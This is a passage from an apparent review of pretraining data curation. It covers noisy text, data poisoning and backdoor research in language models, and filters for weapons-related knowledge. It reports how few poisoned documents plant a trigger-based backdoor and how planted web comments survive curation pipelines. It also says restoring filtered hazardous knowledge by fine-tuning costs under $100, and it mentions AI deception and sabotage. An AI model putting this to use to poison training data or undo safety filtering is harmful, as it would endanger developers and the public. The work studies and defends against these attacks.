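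This is about a third of the right probability for an ordinary document, and increasing the model's size cannot correct it. Mohri and colleagues compared two 330-million-parameter models, one trained on ordinary text alone and the other on the same text plus twice as much shuffled text. The model trained with shuffled text had lower loss over whole documents, but its advantage shrank as they measured shorter openings, and disappeared on the first token alone. This is good evidence that the model uses context to recognise shuffled text. The error matters little in practice, because most prompts are longer than a few tokens.

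In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models on noisy text and measured the share of attention that corrupted positions gave to earlier corrupted positions. In models trained from scratch, this share grew during training, so the models were increasingly using noise to predict more noise. Guo and colleagues consider this a weakness, but it could also be how a model keeps noise from affecting its predictions for good text. The measurement therefore does not settle whether the explanation by Mohri and colleagues is right.

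Guo and colleagues reduced this attention with a short warm-up before pretraining. They trained the model on sequences from 1,000 small recurrent networks with random parameters, which produce text that looks like noise but has patterns over time. A 1-billion-parameter model then trained on data with 15% noise needed 49% fewer tokens to match one without the warm-up. Much of the benefit also appeared with clean data. The warm-up reduced perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 41% for models trained with 15% noise and by 33% for models trained on clean text.

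Unwanted behaviour may also be easier to remove later if a model has learned to separate good text from bad. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on different proportions of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the models' output more toxic, but it also gave toxicity a more distinct internal representation. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it generated text then reduced toxicity with less damage to its other abilities. The benefit depends on this adjustment, because without it the model is more toxic.

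### From 10 billion tokens to the whole crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny by current standards, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and RefinedWeb on larger samples. The table shows when a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook the best result that a model of the same size could reach on RefinedWeb at any length of training.

| Unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Training tokens |
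|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | About 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | About 3 | About 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | About 10 | About 100 billion |

When the sample was 15 times larger, unfiltered text needed about 150 times as much training to outperform filtered text. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text on the smallest sample but never matched it on the largest. Models with more parameters needed fewer passes over the data. If the model is too small for a very large sample, it may start to overfit before unfiltered text becomes the better choice, and more training will not help.

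Mohri and colleagues used these results to estimate the compute at which training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat training on their RefinedWeb version. They made two estimates, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4, and the other assuming four passes over the data. Both give about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times their estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for current frontier training, which they base on xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. It is also ten times the largest training run projected by 2030 in a forecast they cite.

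Both estimates imply 10^30 FLOP of compute, but the model sizes differ about tenfold. At 600 tokens per parameter, that compute would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 passes over the crawl. With four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

The prediction also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. By the usual formula, the 1-billion-parameter model needed about 6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach the crossing point on that sample, so the predicted budget is more than a billion times greater. The fitted lines match their points closely, but each line has at most five points, one per model size. Some of those points are projections from runs that ended before the unfiltered text had caught up. The figure of 10^30 is better read as a sign that the crossing is far off than as a forecast.

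Duplicates could move the crossing further away. A small random sample rarely contains two copies of the same page, but the full crawl contains many duplicates, as Ai2 found when it built Dolma 3. One pass over the raw crawl would therefore include less new text than the samples suggest. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't expect it to change their general conclusion.

For now, compute is usually scarcer than data, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while that is the case. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose developers had about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens, more than their budget and schedule allowed them to use. So they tightened their filters and saved the most difficult and valuable text for the later stages of training. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full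 reply to Mohri and colleagues or a larger replication.

### False statements and contradictory data

Mohri and colleagues expect some kinds of bad text to remain harmful. A model can separate shuffled pages from ordinary ones because they look different, but it can't identify a false statement in ordinary prose that way. If a model reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough, they expect it to learn the wrong capital.

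They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. To check, they searched for documents related to questions from the MMLU exam and asked GPT-5 mini whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of documents.

| Subject | Support | Refute | Related, but neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 |
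| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 |

Supporting documents outnumber refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. However, the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords that are easy to search for, and exam facts attract less misinformation than disputed medical treatments or politics. The table therefore provides little evidence about topics where false claims are common.

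Their appendix gives a condition for when a filter improves factual accuracy. It assumes that a large model answers a question by weighing the training examples most similar to it. Let P be the share of those examples that give the right answer, w the share of wrong examples the filter keeps, and r the share of right examples it keeps. The filter lowers the loss on the right answer by

−ln( P + (1 − P) · w/r )

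This is positive only if w is smaller than r, so the filter has to keep right documents at a higher rate than wrong ones. In medical genetics, about 92% of the documents that take a side are right. If a filter keeps 2% of the right documents and 1% of the wrong ones, the share that are right rises to about 96%. If the filter favours polished writing and the wrong documents are more polished, it might keep 3% of the wrong ones, and the share that are right would fall to about 88%. A strict quality filter can therefore make a model less accurate even if it removes nearly all the wrong documents.

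Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, which distinguishes data selection that improves the best result a model can eventually reach from selection that only gets it there sooner. In their mathematical model of a simple classifier, selecting examples gave a better eventual result than keeping everything only when some training labels conflicted with the test labels. False statements resemble those conflicting labels, while junk mostly does not, since it gives no competing answers to real questions.

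They also propose a way to predict whether selection will have a lasting benefit. A developer trains one model without selection and takes the difference between its loss on the target text and its loss on its own training text, then subtracts the same difference for a reference model, because some text is harder to predict. A result near zero suggests that selection will only speed up training. But this check, like a perplexity filter, could miss a few false sentences, and Wang and colleagues warn that a value near zero does not prove that the target and training text match.

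The web has also changed since Mohri and colleagues' crawl, which ends before 2023 and probably contains little text written by language models. They do not know whether a larger share would do harm. If fluent pages repeat the same model's mistakes, those errors would be consistent, and a bigger model with more training could learn them even more thoroughly.

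## Poisoned documents and the filters meant to stop them

The false statements described in earlier sections mostly reach training sets by accident. An attacker who plants text can choose a phrase or claim that few other documents mention, and developers did not design their quality filters to look for planted text. The risk depends on how much planted text it takes to change a model and how much remains after curation.

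### What a small share of poisoned text can do

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models from scratch on poisoned data and checked whether the effects remained after the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. They used five sizes of Ai2's earlier OLMo design, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the tokens and appeared at random points. The later training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

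The team tested four effects in separate models. Three were backdoors, which need a trigger, meaning the phrase that sets off the behaviour.

| Intended effect | Trigger | Result after both stages of later training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the text of the prompt | Yes | More text leaked than a hand-written request got from clean models, except at the smallest size |
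| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Preferring one product, or a false fact, over another | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The researchers counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under another model was above 100. Without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models gave responses with indistinguishable perplexity, so ordinary tests would probably not reveal the backdoor.

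Even before safety training, the models could not reliably write a coherent answer to a harmful request, so that training does not explain their failure to comply. The trigger changed their behaviour, but often only by making their text incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more complex behaviours take more examples to learn, so a more capable model or more poison might give a different result.

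The gibberish backdoor clearly survived the later training even when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million out of 100 billion. At 0.01%, its effect was about as strong as at 0.1%.

All five models trained on the same number of tokens, so these results cannot show whether success depends on the share of poisoned text or on its amount. The difference matters to large developers because 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token training run would be 150 million tokens, which is much harder to plant than one million.

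### Why more clean data does not dilute a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, distinguished between the two possibilities. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in separate runs, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

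The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the team saw no successful attack with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack's success depended only on the poisoned share of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smaller model would have needed about 5,400 for the larger one.

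The two studies found compatible thresholds, although they used different documents and tests. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues found that 420,000 tokens were enough, but 168,000 were not.

A model learns to match how often each token follows a context, which may explain why clean text gives so little protection. If the context is a rare trigger, only the poisoned documents contain it, and gibberish always follows it there. Adding a billion clean documents without the trigger leaves that frequency at 100%. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues suggest may offset any weakening of the attack by the extra clean text.

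A false claim answers a question that other documents may answer correctly. In experiments by Churina and colleagues, the false version of a fact made up about the same share of the model's answers as of the texts on that fact. Clean data can therefore dilute a falsehood if it covers the same question, but a larger collection may add very little text on an obscure question.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on documents that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Across shares of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned documents switched language about equally often. Models needed more poisoned documents when many appeared in the same training step, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate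 steps. A small number of planted documents scattered through a large collection would rarely fall into the same step.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. Both models could already write coherent answers, unlike the models in which Zhang and colleagues had tried to implant a similar behaviour. That fits the suggestion that the earlier attack failed because its models were too weak.

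Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. The Pythia models switched language less often after at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, but the decline was slow and varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. The team tested only three such mixtures, so they could not determine what makes a backdoor last. Developers usually shuffle their data, so poisoned documents would continue to appear until the end of pretraining, and any such weakening would have to come from later training.

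Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. Their backdoors were also simple, and teaching an AI agent a harmful sequence of actions might take more examples. Models with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens are small by current standards, so applying the fixed count to the largest models is an extrapolation. Neither team passed its documents through a curation pipeline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter might well have caught documents in which much of the text was gibberish. They expect prompt repetition and false comparisons to pass most filters because the documents are in normal English, but they did not test this.

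### How much planted text survives curation

In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often text added to the comment section of a web page would reach a finished training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

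Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. The team estimated the first probability from 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl release from late 2025. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real websites. They then ran the altered copies through the tools that Ai2 used for Dolma 3. The next table divides the filters into three steps.

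| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the total is about 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). Deduplication had no effect on survival in this test.

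The filters removed most pages, poisoned or not, so the 5.5% survival rate for pages with planted comments doesn't show that they detect poison. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Ai2's own counts for Dolma 3 suggest a roughly similar pass rate for web pages in general. Its rules and language filter kept 15% of documents, and its selection by topic and quality kept 32% of those that reached it, or about 5% for the two together.

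These filters score whole documents, which explains much of the result. A 37-word comment hardly changes the score of a 1,000-word page, so a planted claim on a well-written page benefits from the quality of the writing around it. The last filter ranks pages by how useful they look for training, and a clear question with a direct answer is unlikely to lower a page's rank.

The first probability is the least certain. A page that shows comments may require an account, hold new posts for approval or block automated ones, and the saved copy does not always show these restrictions. An appendix to the paper lists 372,883 pages with comments, of which 23% appeared to accept posts without an account. If only those pages counted, the total would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. The appendix also lists more than twice as many pages with comments as the team examined in total, according to the main text,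 and the paper does not reconcile the two counts.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%), but the first figure is a share of the pages crawled and the second is a share of the finished collection. If pages with comments pass the filters as often as other pages, about 2.4% of the finished web documents would include comment text. An attacker could affect at most that share through this route, and only by reaching every page with comments.

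They also combine their estimate with the finding of Souly and colleagues, and calculate that an attacker would need to attempt about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the finished set. This calculation combines two different kinds of poison. The 250 documents that created a backdoor contained 420,000 tokens, many of them gibberish, while 250 short comments of about 50 tokens each would contain only 12,500. The filter test also used readable questions and answers. Neither study shows that 250 short comments would create a backdoor.

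Some text from outside parties never reaches the training set. The team found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages, and none held a text advertisement. Ad networks fill the slots only when a browser opens the page. The team also loaded 10,000 pages in a browser and still found no wording from advertisers in the text of the pages themselves. A developer worried about planted text can therefore give comments priority over advertisements.

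All these estimates come from the Dolma 3 tools, so planted text might survive at different rates in other pipelines. Large developers also run their own crawlers, which may collect different pages. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text could reach a higher concentration in languages with little text on the web. These languages also have fewer pages that could contradict a false claim.

### What rewriting removes

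Graf and colleagues also tested whether rewriting pages with a language model removes planted text. They added four kinds of poison to pages that had already passed the filters, using between 257 and 310 pages for each kind. GPT-4o mini then paraphrased each page, one passage at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
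| A repeated instruction after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| An answer to a harmful request after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the unnatural strings, because a paraphrase in good English leaves them out. This should be enough to stop a backdoor, which needs both the trigger and the behaviour that follows it. But most of the unsafe answers remained, and a model could still learn from them as ordinary text.

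About two thirds of the false or biased claims also remained, as expected from a rewriter that follows its source. This is more worrying than a surviving trigger because it affects anyone who asks about the subject. The protection against backdoors also depends on whether the developer trains on the original pages as well. Maini and colleagues trained on equal amounts of original and paraphrased text, so the original half would still have contained any triggers.

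### How much planted comments change a model

A poisoning attack works only if the text reaches the training set and training on it changes the model's output. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in comments that favoured one company over a rival, using three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers, trained on 40 of them, and used the other 20 to test whether the model gave the favoured company's name a higher probability.

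Unpoisoned models preferred the planted company in 51% to 57% of cases. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. The number of poisoned tokens is the poisoned share multiplied by the length of each training run.

| Parameters | Share of poisoned tokens | Poisoned tokens | Base model | After instruction training |
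|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
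| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than their share of the training data does. The smallest model, with 0.01% of its tokens poisoned, and the 709-million-parameter model, with 0.001%, saw nearly the same number of poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the larger model had ten times as much clean text per poisoned token. The effect levels off at about 20 points once a model has seen a few million poisoned tokens. This extends the fixed-count result to a planted opinion with no trigger, although differences in model size could explain some of the pattern. Ordinary web text probably contains few direct comparisons of these companies, so adding more of it does little to counter the planted opinion.

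Instruction training removed much of the effect, and it removed more in the larger models. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shifts of one to three points could be noise, because the test covered only three pairs of companies, with 20 questions for each.

Zhang and colleagues, however, found that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after both stages of later training. They tested 100 comparisons instead of three, which makes their result harder to attribute to chance. The two teams used different instruction data. Neither tested why the effect fades in some models but not others, so developers cannot yet count on instruction training to remove a planted opinion.

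The same problem appears in medicine, where false advice can injure people. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone in New York, and his colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile in a *Nature Medicine* study published in January 2025. They found a significantly greater risk of medical harm when misinformation made up as little as 0.001% of the training data. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report a 4.8% rise in harmful completions at that level.

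According to the technology site TechSpot, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, and neither prompt changes nor instruction tuning undid the effect. A benchmark covers a fixed set of facts, so an attacker can target facts it leaves out. A developer who compares only average scores before and after adding a data source could therefore accept poisoned text without noticing.

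### Detectors that look for unusual examples

Anomaly detectors learn what most examples in a dataset look like and flag those that differ. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested three of them in September 2026, along with a language model that judged each example. The dataset contained 5,040 ordinary mathematics questions with answers and 100 poisoned examples designed to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. The researchers set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the share that was poisoned.

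Each detector ran on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. In five of these nine tests, the detector found no poison. The best result came from a detector called CVDD when it ran on the answers alone. It found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, for an F1 score of 0.378. It found no poisoned examples when it ran on the questions alone.

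The language model did much worse, with an F1 of 0.024. It found 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, about what random selection would achieve. The researchers had asked it to check whether each example fitted the task, answered the question, was safe and respected privacy. The poisoned examples were ordinary questions and answers on mathematics, none of them false or offensive. The harm came from what a model learned from the whole set, which cannot be detected by judging one example at a time.

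Fine-tuning data should be easier to filter than a web crawl because the examples cover one subject in one format. A web collection includes poems, price lists and source code, so an unusual document is far more likely to be harmless. Suppose a collection has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and CVDD performs as it did on the mathematics answers. It would find 97 of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag about 3.3 million good ones. The 153 it missed may or may not be enough to create a backdoor, since 100 documents failed to create one and 250 succeeded.

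An attacker can also make up for a filter by planting more. If n documents have to survive and the filter catches a share r of them, the attacker needs

n / (1 − r)

If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents to succeed, an attacker facing a filter that catches 90% of them must plant 2,500. The attack then takes more work and is easier to notice, but the filter cannot rule it out unless it catches nearly all poisoned documents.

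Filters that search for a known trigger can also miss poisoned data that doesn't contain it. Souly and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who made a model learn a response to certain prompts even though those prompts never appeared in its training data.

### Tracing, provenance and checks on answers

Influence tracing would start from the model's behaviour instead of the document. A developer who sees a model produce gibberish or a false claim could use that output as the test problem for the influence score described earlier, then look for the documents that made the output more probable. This should suit backdoors in principle, because a few hundred documents account for the whole behaviour. But someone has to discover the bad output first, and for a backdoor that means finding the trigger. Exact scores also take too much compute to calculate for a whole collection. None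 of the poisoning studies discussed here tested influence tracing.

Graf and colleagues propose three checks based on where text comes from. Developers could remove comments during extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. They could give less weight to pages that let anyone post, or mark those pages for closer inspection. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

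The team did not test any of these. Removing all comments would be the simplest protection against this route, but it would discard useful explanations, such as the highly rated Reddit posts that helped train the best classifier in *DataComp-LM*. Filtering comments separately would at least prevent a planted comment from passing the classifier because it appears with a good article, though a classifier has less to judge by when the text is short.

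Comparing copies of a page would catch text added after the first crawl, but most new comments are harmless, so the check would flag many ordinary pages and a second test would be needed to find the poisoned ones. It also conflicts with Ai2's rule for Dolma 3, which keeps the newest of several near-copies, the one most likely to contain a new comment. Keeping an older copy instead would be a simple change, but it would also lose corrections and wouldn't help with pages crawled only once.

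Oermann and colleagues instead checked the model's answers. Their program recognises medical terms in an answer and looks up the relationships between them in a knowledge graph, a database that records facts as links, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it detected 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. Artsi and colleagues give an F1 score of 85.7%. If both figures describe the same test, about one in five flags was a false alarm.

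This result is far better than the anomaly detectors', but the tasks are different. The program compares a statement with recorded facts, while an anomaly detector can compare an example only with other examples. The program works with any model and doesn't change the training data, so the falsehood remains in the model and could affect answers that the program does not check. It also needs a reliable database for the subject. Medicine has such databases, but no equivalent exists for questions such as whether Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus.

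| Method | Where it was tested | Result | Tested on pretraining text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules and quality filters | Comments simulated on crawled pages | Planted text survived about as often as ordinary comments | Yes, on a sample |
| Paraphrasing | About 300 pages for each kind of poison | Triggers mostly gone, about two thirds of claims left | Yes, on a small sample |
| Anomaly detectors | 5,140 fine-tuning examples | Best F1 0.378 | No |
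| Language model as judge | The same examples | F1 0.024 | No |
| Influence tracing | Not tested in these studies | – | No |
| Provenance and snapshot checks | Proposals only | – | No |
| Knowledge graph | Answers from poisoned medical models | 91.9% of harmful content found | No, it checks answers |

None of these studies tested a method aimed specifically at poison on a full pretraining collection. To get such evidence, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant their own harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several concentrations, and check which ones still work in the finished model. If developers added these documents before curation, they could also count how many each filter removed. Because they would know every trigger in advance, they could measure what a detector misses, which is impossible with an attacker's documents that nobody has found.

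## Filtering out hazardous text, and repeating the filtering with each new model

When developers filter out hazardous text, such as papers that could help someone make a biological weapon, they know what to look for because they choose the subject. They don't know this in advance with planted text, which is partly why it is hard to filter. They can also measure whether a filter for hazardous text worked by training one model on the filtered text and another on the full text, then testing both on the subject.

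### Choosing a classifier for text about weapons

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for the best way to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table lists the main kinds of classifier they compared.

| Classifier | How it judges a document | Compute |
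|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks it against written rules | Very high |
| Loss comparison | A model specialised in weapons text predicts it much better than a general model does | Very high |
| Fine-tuned model | A small model applies what it learned from labelled examples | Moderate |
| fastText | Words and word pairs | Low |
| Name matching | Density of names from a list of hazardous items | Lowest |

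The loss comparison is the same subtraction as in CoLoR-Filter, except that here it finds text to discard.

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmless documents answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful ones, a version of the model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons. The prompted model had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94.

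Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a whole pretraining collection takes too much compute, so the team used the small model instead. The team also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models trained on the two-step filter's output did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text, so the filter had failed. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the model-written documents in the classifier test. A high F1 score on such documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work.

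With the small model alone as the filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

If each model guessed whenever it had not learned the answer, these scores imply that the model trained without the filter had learned about 12% of the answers and the model trained with it about 8%. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Both models trained on the same number of documents, so a shortage of text does not explain the difference.

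The unfiltered model had learned so little about the subject that we can't tell from this experiment how much knowledge the filter would remove from a large model. The team also chose its filter and threshold after seeing results on the same test, so results on new questions may be worse than the 33%.

### A model that never read about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a much larger effect by removing far more text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons.

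The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for key terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage, where a small classifier separates hazardous from ordinary biology. About 92% of documents never reach the classifier, which helps keep the whole filter below 1% of training compute.

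The strongest results did not need the second stage. For the first 500 billion tokens, the filtered models trained without the 8.4% of documents that the list of terms flagged. In the last 50 billion tokens, the list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

The original biology questions in WMDP are a poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble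 its internal activity when it processes hazardous text, suppressed the answers more. Neither method caused much loss on unrelated subjects.

Filtering had a clearer advantage when someone tried to restore the knowledge. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models still resisted such attempts after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

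Ten thousand steps would cost an attacker little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing this filter would take less than $100 of rented computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and collecting truly dangerous material would require more expertise.

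However, the data filtered out of some models are easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins. These models learn from sequences of amino acids as language models learn from text. The filter harmed predictions about viruses more as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and cost only $47 to $79 for the largest model.

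A developer may be able to make the filtered knowledge harder for an attacker to restore by training against the hazardous text as well as removing it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted ordinary training on filtered text with steps that raised the loss on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss as they needed when the text had only been filtered.

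### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

A model can also use hazardous information that it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts.

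Filtering therefore gives less protection when a model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the added danger may be small if the user could find and read the same page. It would be larger if the user needed the model to explain the page or combine it with others. Companies that keep their models' weights private could make use of this limitation by giving only trusted users access to a database on the removed subject.

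O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with either subtle or obvious errors, then added the rewritten documents near the end of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the answers. The team also suspects that errors invented separately for each document did not teach the models a coherent false belief, which fits Krestnikov's finding that models learn consistent errors more readily than random ones.

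### Removing tokens instead of documents

Hazardous passages can appear in otherwise useful documents. An article about hydroponic farming might include two sentences on E. coli, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens related to the subject they were filtering out. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

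They tested two versions, loss masking and token removal. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Removal hides more but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

Rathi and Radford labelled single tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe. They marked tokens that strongly activated features related to medicine, along with some neighbouring tokens, and trained a much smaller classifier on these labels.

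They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the compute if documents had been filtered, and less than one seven-thousandth if tokens had been removed. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. At 521 million parameters, filtering tokens did less damage to the prediction of biology papers than filtering documents, for the same damage to the prediction of medical text.

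The difference was smaller on exams. Models trained with either kind of filter scored near chance on two sets of medical questions. In free-form answers, they used medical words but usually got the facts wrong, for example by describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Randomly changing even a small share of the labels made the filter much weaker. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, since a large enough model can learn the ordinary material from what remains. But filters that removed more text also did more damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

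Token removal was also the hardest filter to undo. Rathi and Radford compared the filters with RMU, a method meant to make a trained model forget a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical performance took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering. The two studies used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery, so the durability of a document filter remains uncertain.

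Not all developers filter for specific hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later models.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Chen and colleagues suggested that developers could also filter out text that describes or encourages deception and sabotage by AI systems. A model trained on many stories about treacherous AI might predict that an AI assistant behaves treacherously, then behave that way itself when told it is an AI assistant.

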